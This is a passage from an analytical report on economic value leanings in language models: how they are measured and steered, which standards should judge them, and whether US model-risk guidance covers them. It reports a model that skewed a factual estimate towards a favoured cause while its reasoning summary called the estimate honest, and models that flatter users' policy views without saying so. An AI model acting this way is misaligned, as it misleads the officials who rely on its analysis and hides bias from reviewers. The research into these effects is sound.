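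Long reasoning can also increase a leaning's effect on a model's answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. They added that the user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that benefited the good cause.

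In one example, a good cause would receive money only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. The model first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions step by step down to 36 million. A one-token test could not detect this process, and a reviewer who read the reasoning would be told there was no bias, because its summary repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A model could shift a policy costing in the same way if the costing depends on several uncertain assumptions.

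### Which findings hold up

The sceptics are more right about the size of preferences than about their direction. Bin Tareaf separated prompt changes that only presented the same information differently from those that changed the content. Changes in presentation altered behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes in content did so in 56 of 111. The few presentation changes that mattered had large effects. For example, listing two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

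Chupilkin's finding that models prefer low unemployment to high unemployment would probably hold if the prompts were reworded. The exact size of the penalty probably would not, and neither would a small gap between two models' implied interest rates in *EconEvals*. This imprecision limits the analysis less because a ministry needs to know only which side of the switching point a model falls on. If estimates from different wordings fall on both sides, the model has no usable leaning on that question, and its recommendation depends on how the economist words the prompt.

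Single choices are also easier to measure than sequences. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, four players decide in each of ten rounds how many points to contribute to a common pool. Human players contribute about half of their points in the first round and around 15% in the last. Of the 11 models tested, 8 were close to the human average in the first round, but none were in the last, and seven contributed more in the last round than in the first. A test of only the first round would have missed this, so a leaning measured in one exchange is weak evidence of how an AI agent will lean when it searches, selects and drafts over many steps.

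Leanings also differ between versions of a model, as they did for the two Gemini models in *EconEvals*. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later release of the same size, cooperated in all of them. Even within a single version, results can change with the prompt. Ministral is either the most risk averse of seven models or an average one, depending on how the question is laid out. A result therefore applies only to the version and setting in which researchers obtained it, and they should report the prompt with it.

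## Can the leanings be steered, and by whom?

If a change of wording can shift a model's leaning by accident, an institution may be able to shift it on purpose. For example, a finance ministry that has settled on an inequality aversion of 1 would want a model's drafts to reflect that number. Steerability is how far and how predictably someone can change a model's behaviour. The methods range from adding a sentence to the prompt to training the model further.

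### Personas and reframing

The easiest way to steer a model is to give it a persona. Cook and colleagues had seven models play the dictator game as each of 60 fictional Americans from an NVIDIA dataset. Each persona had an age, an occupation, a home town and a short character sketch. The researchers varied the persona's wording and its position in the prompt, and collected about 25,000 offers per model. The persona and its position explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but less than 6% for each of the other six models.

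Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona and became more generous when given one, though less so if the character had a background in business, education or a technical subject. Other models tended to keep their preference for even splits and change only the reasons they gave. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% of the pot and explained that this fitted her "professional values". A ministry that told a model to write as a senior Treasury official might likewise get the same leaning in an official's vocabulary, which would make it harder to notice.

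The personas did not tell the models how much to value fairness, so they are a weak test of direct instructions. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions more directly in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, or that it balanced self-interest against a moral rule, and it cooperated at high rates either way. Simulated members of the Federal Reserve's committee did follow their personas, but those prompts stated each member's views on interest rates.

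Reframing changes the story around a game while keeping its payoffs. In one version of the dictator game by Cook and colleagues, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. The trader loses the discount if the buyer accepts, and sells at the full price if the buyer refuses. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The models' reasoning suggests that the new story worked partly by steering them away from the academic literature on the game.

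The two versions differ morally, although they are mathematically the same. Few people think a trader owes a bank a discount, and human players also give less to strangers than to people they know. The shift may therefore be a sensible response to a different situation, with the leaning unchanged. It still matters to a ministry, because two economists could get different advice on the same energy payment if one described it as "support for households" and the other as "a transfer financed by taxpayers".

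Reframing is also hard to control, because the same wording can make one model more patient and another less patient. When the researchers described the job search as the sale of a financial asset, Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor fell from 0.64 to 0.18, while Phi 4's rose from 0.20 to 0.58.

### Control vectors

A control vector replaces trial and error over wording with a numerical setting. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. One told the model "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent", and both continued with the currency trade. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each internal step. Subtracting the activations for the "fair" prompt from those for the "rational" one gives a direction. They used many pairs so that the direction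 would not depend on one phrase. While the model processed a new prompt, they changed its activations at each step:

steered activations = original activations + s × direction

The number s sets the strength. Positive values moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and negative values moved them towards half. This is encouraging because the researchers built the vector from the currency trade, and it still worked on a differently worded game. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers, but only at extreme settings.

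Steering worked less well in the job search. Because each day carries a small chance of death, a model might treat waiting as a question of risk instead of patience. The researchers therefore built one vector for risk and one for patience, but both worked inconsistently. The risk vector moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Phi 4's factor never rose above about 0.85 a day, far below the roughly 0.9999 that matches an ordinary yearly discount rate.

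The prompts create a further difficulty because "rationally optimizing" suggests careful calculation as well as selfishness. A vector built from the contrast between the prompts may capture both traits, so a ministry that used it to make a model fairer might also make the model worse at optimising.

### Steering one concept at a time

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate such concepts. At each layer, a model stores its working state in a few thousand numbers, each contributing to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts this state into a much longer list of numbers and reconstructs the original from the list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so nearly all entries are zero for any text. Each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to one concept. To steer the model, researchers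 increase one feature and add the corresponding change to the model's state.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, applied this to Gemma 2 9B, for which Google had released an autoencoder with 131,072 features. They generated texts on 46 economic topics, found 7,278 features that these texts activated, and picked one associated with risk aversion. They then asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds.

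Turning up the risk-aversion feature smoothly raised the probability that the model chose bonds. Telling the model in the prompt to be "10%" or "20%" more risk-averse also raised the probability, but in jumps. The probability also jumped in the newer GPT-5.5 when the researchers steered it by prompt. Telling the model to be more risk-averse also changed features for unrelated topics, and the largest of these changes was about half the size of the change in the risk-aversion feature.

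A second test showed why those extra changes matter. The model had to choose between two equally risky projects with net present values of $12 million and $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, and the model picked the better project at every feature setting. But when prompted to be sufficiently more risk averse, it switched to the worse one. An instruction to care more about poor households could similarly lead a model to recommend a policy that leaves everyone worse off, including the poor. An institution can test for this by including pairs of policies in which one is better for every group.

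Steering a feature can improve accuracy. Gemma classified 67.6% of company news alerts as good for the share price, which the researchers regarded as too optimistic. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment lowered that proportion to 58.4% and slightly improved a simulated trading strategy, raising its return per unit of risk from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be more negative cut the proportion to 0.2% or less and eliminated most of the strategy's value.

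Still, these results are narrower than they look. The "risk aversion" feature is publicly labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", which covers much more than investment. The comparison of internal changes also favours the autoencoder by design, because the researchers changed one of its features directly and then used the same list of features to measure prompting's side effects.

Steering can change a model's factual claims as well as its values, so it could be abused. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the unsteered model wrongly predicted that the 2008 crisis would raise the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. When they turned up a feature for quantitative easing (central bank purchases of bonds), the model predicted a fall instead and gave a coherent explanation about rate cuts. They knew from professional forecasts which way the answer should go. Someone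 who merely wanted a forecast of lower rates could do the same, and a reader would see only a plausible argument.

### Training in a preference

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour persists without any special prompt. Buchanan and Foster used it to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen level of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target value of β should favour one over the other. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between that figure and its own logit gap. On pairs it had not seen in training, the results were:

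| Target β | Estimated β after training | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report place both outside. The misses hardly matter in practice. In the earlier choice between a portfolio returning 5% and a riskier one returning 12%, the trained model would pick the safer portfolio 28% of the time, compared with 54% before training and the 27% implied by the second target.

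Training also made the model treat identical portfolios almost evenly. But the version with the higher target became more sensitive to irrelevant third options, and its score on that check fell from 0.92 to 0.80. All the tests used portfolios and one-token answers, so they do not show how the model would write about risk in a policy brief.

Lu and colleagues tried to instil broader preferences in GPT-4o, using 400 worked examples for each type of agent. The examples came from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One set showed the choices of a purely self-interested player. The other showed a player who gives half the weight to self-interest and half to a moral rule: choose what would work best if everyone chose the same. They then estimated each model's guilt (its dislike of being ahead) and its weight on the moral rule from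 three games:

| Model | Guilt: target | Guilt: estimate | Weight on the moral rule: target | Weight on the moral rule: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | none | 0.61 | none | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Moral version | 0 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Most estimates moved towards their targets, but the self-interested version's weight on the moral rule moved away from its target. That version also cooperated every time it moved first, even though defecting was more profitable given its stated beliefs about the other player. The researchers suspect that cooperating first was the best choice in too many of the training examples.

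The training carried over to a simulated market with two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version set the price that economic theory predicts for such firms, the moral version priced well below it, and the original GPT-4o priced somewhat above it. An institution might welcome a preference that carries over to new tasks, but this also means that 400 examples about an abstract game can change how a model sets prices. A model retrained for one purpose therefore needs to be tested again for its others. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) had already studied how training data influences political and economic bias together.

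None of these experiments set ε, the inequality aversion in a distributional weight, or a social discount rate. They make it plausible that a ministry could train a model to use a chosen value for either, but nobody has yet shown that the model's policy drafts would follow it.

### Side effects

Evidence on accuracy after fine-tuning is fairly reassuring. Lu and colleagues found that their training left GPT-4o's performance on short factual questions roughly unchanged and made the model harder to trick into harmful answers. Changing activations directly seems riskier. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested showed a significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points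 on a four-point scale, whereas adding a random direction changed scores by about 0.007.

The side effects of steering are also hard to predict. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. Tracing how a change spreads through the model worked better, correctly predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the major cases. These tests covered general behaviours, not economic values, so whether steering a model towards equality would also make it more impatient remains untested.

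Other work disputes that steering a model's activations has fewer side effects than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no current steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering worked about as well as prompting or better for traits such as personality, but the text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting.

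The type of output may explain part of the conflict with the results on risk aversion. Gemma answered the investment questions with a single digit, which can't become repetitive or incoherent the way a two-page brief can. Ministries mostly want briefs, so for now the less favourable results better reflect how they would use a model.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

A user can steer a model without intending to, because models tend to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the economist writes, "I think the targeted payment is fairer. Please compare the two options." The draft may lean further towards the payment than it would after a neutral request. A colleague who says they prefer the tax cut may get a draft that favours it. Each could then mistake the model's agreement for independent support.

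Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, including questions about the economy, welfare and energy. For each dilemma, the model commented on a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Some prompts included the user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both. A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, placed each comment on a left–right scale.

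Opinions and identities each shifted the comments, but a model sensitive to one was not necessarily sensitive to the other. Their combined effect on a model was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The prompts also told the models not to mention the user's identity, so a reader would have no sign that the analysis had been tailored.

A good analyst should sometimes change position in response to an argument, so a model that does so is not always at fault. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models' positions changed significantly when the prompt included arguments for or against a claim, which could be reasonable. Fu and colleagues' design is more informative because, when they tested opinions alone, the user argued for one side using only evidence already in the news item, which gave the model no new information about the policy.

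Users steer a model much more by arguing with it than by asking it direct questions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classified Llama 4 Maverick as sycophantic on 34.2% of 38 topics when the user asked directly, and on 94.7% when the user argued. With direct questions, the rate ranged from 5.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78.9% for Mistral Large 3. The topics included abortion and the death penalty, so the figures may not apply to tax policy. But an economist who spends an hour debating a draft with a model is more like the user who argues than one who asks a single question.

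Earlier conversations can also steer a model's leanings. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had people rate how closely a model's explanations of ten US political topics matched their own views. An assistant that remembers months of an official's work has plenty of material from which to infer the official's views.

Assigning the model a fixed role only partly protects against steering by users. Fu and colleagues gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The persona changed the model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user could shift it. A ministry could therefore correct a model's average leaning and still leave each economist with a draft tilted towards their own opinion. A preference audit that uses only neutral questions would not detect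 this tilt.

### Who has access to the controls

The methods differ in who can use them on a closed commercial model, whose weights the developer keeps private:

| Method | Access it requires | Who can use it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or reframing | The prompt | User, institution or developer |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a tuning service | The developer, and customers if it sells such a service |
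| Control vector or sparse autoencoder | The weights and activations | The developer |

Customers of most commercial models lack the access that internal methods need. Chen and colleagues, for example, reported only prompt steering for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI still controlled the underlying model. Customers of a closed model therefore depend mainly on prompts, which are the least precise method and the one that any user can override.

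The developer can change the leaning for all its customers at once, and may do so without thinking about economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated when Lu and colleagues gave them the same tasks. An institution could therefore reverse a leaning just by switching to another model from the same company. The comparison does not show what a routine update would do, because these are separate products. Unless its contract requires the developer to give notice of changes, the institution may learn of them only from its own tests.

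With an open-weight model, the institution can use every method in the table, but so can anyone inside it who runs the software. A control vector changes neither the prompt nor the stored weights, so a reviewer who checked only those two would not find it.

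## Against whose values should a model be judged?

An institution that wants to steer a model needs a target value. Suppose tests show that a model drafts analyses as if inequality aversion (ε) were 1.2. British guidance uses almost the same value, while an unweighted American analysis uses zero. The model's leaning can be called a fault only after someone has decided which value it should use.

### The institution's mandate and published numbers

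The most obvious standard is the set of value parameters that government departments publish and their analysts already have to use. The ministers in charge of these departments answer to voters. An economist who quietly substituted a private view would be overstepping, and at least the same limits should apply to a model that drafts for the economist.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, sets ε at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. In the version of the energy choice with a switching point of 0.37, without weights the payment is worth 100 million less than the tax cut, but at ε = 1.3 it is worth about 268 million more. Analysts who apply weights must show both the weighted and unweighted results, and decision makers are responsible for balancing them against risk and the effect on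 public finances. A draft that reports only the weighted gain therefore breaks the Green Book's rules, even though its ε is correct.

The British discount rate has just changed. It was 3.5% for the first 30 years until the Budget of October 2026, when the government cut it to 3%. The cut followed an independent review by two academics, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Their recommendation breaks down as follows:

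| Component of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth effect (η × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Catastrophic risk | 1% | none |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice | none | 0.125% |
| Risk of a typical project | none | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

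Very little of this reflects a new view about future people. Pure time preference stayed the same, and the increase in η, the most clearly ethical change, pushed the rate up. Slower expected growth and the new allowance for disasters brought it down. The decision was still political. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the Treasury presented the cut as part of its plans to boost investment and wanted to give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing". Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), and will review the rate every five years.

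Freeman and Groom also wanted ε lowered to 1.25 to match η. The official page for the guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), describes the October update as a change to discounting, so the weights presumably still use 1.3. The difference would rarely matter. At 1.3, a policy that takes 100 from households on twice the median income passes if at least 16.5 reaches households on half the median, compared with 17.7 at 1.25.

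The values in American guidance have changed more abruptly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, publishes Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The sea wall passes at 3% and fails at 7%, so an analyst could follow the guidance and still not know whether to recommend it.

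In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both rates with a 2% rate, falling to 1.1% for effects in the later 2100s. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, explains that a "shadow price of capital" would serve the purpose of the 7% rate. Analysts would count a dollar taken from investment as worth more than a dollar of consumption, then discount everything at the same rate. The revision also let agencies apply distributional weights and suggested an ε of 1.4.

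The new Circular A-4 did not last long. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. On 29 January 2025, the Department of Transportation told its staff to return to the 2003 text (Sabin Center, *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*). Two days later, President Trump ordered the new version revoked for all agencies, and OMB revoked it in February. In April, OMB's director also replaced the companion guidance on federal programmes with a 1992 text, which has a standard discount rate of 7% (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

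In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) still held the view he had given as one of eight peer reviewers, that an update was justified, with some caveats. Critics also doubt that an order could lawfully undo the revision. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* cites their argument that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act constrains how OMB changes such guidance.

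A model that implies an ε of 1.2 is therefore close to the official value in London. It was also close to the value suggested in Washington in 2024, but it has no official support there now. Defenders of this standard can reply that this is what democratic control means, and that a model should follow the guidance in force, as a civil servant would. In that case, the institution has to supply the current numbers, because a model trained mostly on older text will have been trained on many British documents that use 3.5% and very few that use 3%.

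The bigger weakness is that the published numbers cover little. The Green Book is mandatory for spending but optional for tax, so it applies more firmly to one of the two energy policies than to the other. The Federal Reserve's mandate includes employment and prices but not λ, the weight on one relative to the other. No official parameter determines which six of sixty studies to put in a brief.

### What the public prefers

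Where official guidance does not cover a question, a model could be judged by what the public wants. Public bodies already use public preferences. The British health department, for example, surveys people about how much they value different health outcomes and uses the answers to price a year of life in good health. If surveying a few thousand people is a legitimate way to set such values, a model that reproduced their answers could extend the method to questions nobody has had the money to survey.

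Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, found that a recent model's preferences were fairly close to those of Americans. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, working conditions and other features, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its implied valuations of several features were similar to the human ones. The researchers present the method as a cheap complement to surveys, not as a source of authority.

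A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by choosing the majority view, so the comparison with another person is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 70% of people prefer life A to life B. Two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, but it will leave out the 30% who prefer B.

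The study also concerns people's choices about their own lives. Someone's willingness to give up income for a longer life is useful evidence of how they value health, but it doesn't show how much of other people's income they would sacrifice for equality. Measuring that would require questions about whole distributions, and the respondents would have to include people outside the United States if the model is meant for a European ministry. Even then, no sample could include the people who will live behind the sea wall in 50 years.

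Even a model that matched public opinion perfectly would have no authority of its own. Average opinion may rest on a misunderstanding of the policy or favour a majority at a minority's expense, and elected governments are free to depart from it for either reason. HM Treasury warns that even people's stated preferences in surveys are often biased or inconsistent, and allows them only where good evidence from actual behaviour is lacking. A model's choice between two stories is further from behaviour than a survey answer, because no one has to live either life. If public opinion should determine ε, a minister can commission a survey, adopt the result and have the model use the published number. Agreement with the public is useful evidence about a model that simulates households, but for a model that advises a ministry it matters only if the ministry has decided to follow the public.

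### Political neutrality

The best argument for judging a model by its neutrality is that a civil service works for governments of different parties, so its tools have to be acceptable to all of them. The United States made neutrality a condition of federal purchasing in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

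OMB issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, for example about system prompts. The guidance relies mainly on this documentation and sets no score that a model must reach. Whether any of the guidance binds the Federal Reserve is a separate legal question.

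Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for tools that put an agenda ahead of accuracy. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. Critics object that the government is using its purchasing power to press its own views on developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that companies might drop bias-reduction efforts that make their models more accurate. The only dogma the order names comes from the president's opponents, which makes it harder to believe that officials would enforce the rule evenly.

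The order forbids developers from building in judgements on purpose, but the leanings in the experiments mostly seem to be by-products of training. A model that penalises inequality because its raters liked considerate answers may therefore not break the rule. For economic analysis, the exception for visible judgements is more useful, because a ministry can make its value judgement plain to the user by printing "ε = 1.3" at the top of the prompt and the draft.

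No value of ε is neutral. One American administration suggested 1.4, and the next returned to unweighted sums. A model set to 0.7, halfway between the two, would satisfy neither side, and it would still recommend the energy payment, whose switching point is 0.37. Zero is not neutral either. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* describes weights as a way to overcome a bias against people on lower incomes.

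Neutrality makes better sense as a rule about equal treatment. If a model rates the same energy payment more highly when a left-wing minister proposes it than when a right-wing one does, the model is flawed whatever the right value of ε. A validator can test for that without deciding how much weight equality deserves.

### Leaving the choice to officials

Perhaps the model should have no value of its own. It would report that the targeted payment is better if ε is above 0.37 and the tax cut is better if ε is below 0.37, and the minister would decide. This keeps the judgement with somebody voters can remove. The Green Book already requires analysts to calculate switching values, at least for the preferred option. A single switching value is also far easier to read than a table with every combination of parameters.

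Freeman and Groom disagree about the discount rate. They recommend that the Green Book give one rate for each level of risk and length of project, and that analysts stop testing alternatives. In their view, a present value should express the Treasury's single best judgement of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they would show the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that officials can debate fairness separately. Fixing the rate would also prevent a department from choosing the lowest rate in a range to justify a project it wants, such as a sea wall.

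Even when a model's analysis is presented as leaving the decision open, the range of ε it tests can determine the recommendation. Freeman and Groom consider values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain. If a model tested only those values, the energy payment would always come out ahead, and the model would report the result as robust. If the range started at 0, the recommendation would depend on the value chosen.

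Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether experts can leave value judgements to others. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin should take more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and held that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis.

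Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. In her example, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed cancer. Each borderline slide had to be classified one way or the other, and a mistake could either cost industry money by exaggerating the danger or harm people's health by understating it.

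A language model makes choices like these whenever it summarises. Suppose an evaluation of last year's energy scheme found that 3% of poor households lost their supply, but with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Whether to include that finding depends on how one weighs the risk of missing real hardship against the risk of a false alarm. No value of ε settles that, and a summary that fully explained the uncertainty of every such finding would be as long as the evaluation. Reporting switching values can therefore remove the model's judgement from the final ranking, but not from the evidence that goes into it.

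In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may play an indirect role, by influencing how much evidence a claim needs, but not a direct role, by acting as evidence for the claim itself. Values played a direct role when the model lowered its estimate of the number of giraffe spots so that a good cause would win a bet, which is wrong whichever standard is used to judge the model. Their role is indirect when a model mentions the uncertain 3% because missed hardship would be serious. That can be legitimate, provided the institution agrees about which mistake is worse and the summary includes the rule the model followed.

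### Compared with the economists on the staff

These standards are all stricter than the ones many institutions apply to their employees. If an economist would otherwise write the brief, it seems fairer to ask whether the model leans more than the economist does.

Economists have leanings. In the 1990s, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed labour and public-finance specialists at 40 leading American universities about their views on policy proposals, their estimates of the relevant economic effects, and their values, including how they would trade efficiency against equity. The respondents' positions on policy followed their values more closely than their estimates. In a 2018 survey of around 200 experts by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, recommended long-term discount rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and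 Zhen Yan found in 2021 that Federal Open Market Committee members' personal experience of inflation helped to explain how hawkishly they voted.

By this standard, a model with an ε of 1.2 would be unremarkable in most finance ministries. But the comparison justifies less than it seems to, because a department head who has worked with an economist for years knows roughly which way that person leans, can ask why they included a sentence, and can give the next brief to someone else. The economist can also be held responsible for the answer.

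Differences between economists also offer some protection. Suppose ten offices each employ one analyst, whose implied values of ε vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average across the offices will typically be off by about 0.16. If all ten instead use one model, drawn from the same spread of values, every office has the same error and the average is typically off by 0.5.

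Analysts are not independent, since they read the same journals and attend the same universities. But economists still agreed with one another on the Chicago panel's statements far less often than models did, even models from different developers. A model's tendency to agree with its user would restore some variety between offices, but only by repeating each office's own opinion.

One advantage of a shared leaning is that a single team can measure it and send the correction to every office, whereas the team would have to address the leanings of ten economists one by one. This works only while the offices use the same version in similar ways. It is unknown whether shared models have already made policy advice more alike. To find out, researchers would have to compare briefs from several ministries before and after they adopted the same model.

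## Do US bank rules on model risk cover these leanings?

Choosing a target value achieves little unless somebody has to check the model against it. US regulators have published guidance on how banks should check their models since at least 2000, so that is a natural place to look for such a requirement. They wrote the guidance for the banks they supervise, not for a central bank's own analysts, but a policy institution could use it too if it covered normative leanings.

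A framework must pass three tests to be useful for this purpose. The scope test is whether it applies to generative models, which produce new text, images or code and include language models. The bias test is whether it requires an institution to look for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including value leanings, as well as errors. The change test is whether it requires validation suited to a system that users can steer with a sentence and its vendor can alter at any time. A framework could easily pass the scope test and fail the others, because validators might check a language model's facts, security and cost without checking which households its answers favour.

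### The guidance of 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance has since been replaced, but the replacement keeps most of its concepts.

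*SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sent to banks in the western states, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be words or expert opinions, as long as the output was a number.

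A language model that scores central bank statements as hawkish or dovish arguably fits this definition, because it turns text into a number. The draft on energy relief doesn't fit, because it only repeats figures from two costings and adds an argument, which is where the leaning is. In a footnote, the regulators left such qualitative approaches outside the guidance but still expected a "rigorous control process" for them, which the letter doesn't describe. Only tasks that end in a number therefore fell within SR 11-7's scope.

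The letter divided validation into three elements, which a bank's model of mortgage defaults can illustrate:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness means examining the model's design and the evidence for it, such as whether it makes sense to predict defaults from income and house prices.
- Ongoing monitoring means checking that staff use the model as intended and that borrowers or markets have not changed in ways that undermine it. Validators can also compare its results with those of alternative models.
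- Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened. If it predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank should probably adjust or rebuild it.

All three rested on a principle the regulators called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks the right incentives, and a junior reviewer whom managers ignore lacks influence.

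SR 11-7 was moderately good at exposing bias in ordinary models. Validators had to identify assumptions and assess their possible impact, so an economist who built an ε of 1.2 into a formula would have had to defend it. A language model's answers can reflect such a value even though nobody entered it, and a validator who reviewed only the documented assumptions would miss it. The letter also required design judgements to be consistent with published research and industry practice. This excludes very little for value parameters, since experts recommend long-term discount rates from 0% to 10%.

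It came closest to passing the change test. Banks had to review each model at least once a year, confirm that any new use was valid, and validate purchased models as thoroughly as their own. But the implied interest rate of Google's Gemini roughly doubled from one version to the next, and a bank that reviewed its models once a year could have used the new version for months before its next review.

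### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* differs from the 2011 letter on several points that matter for language models:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates |
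| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Consequences that count as model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, as appropriate | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
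| Status | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

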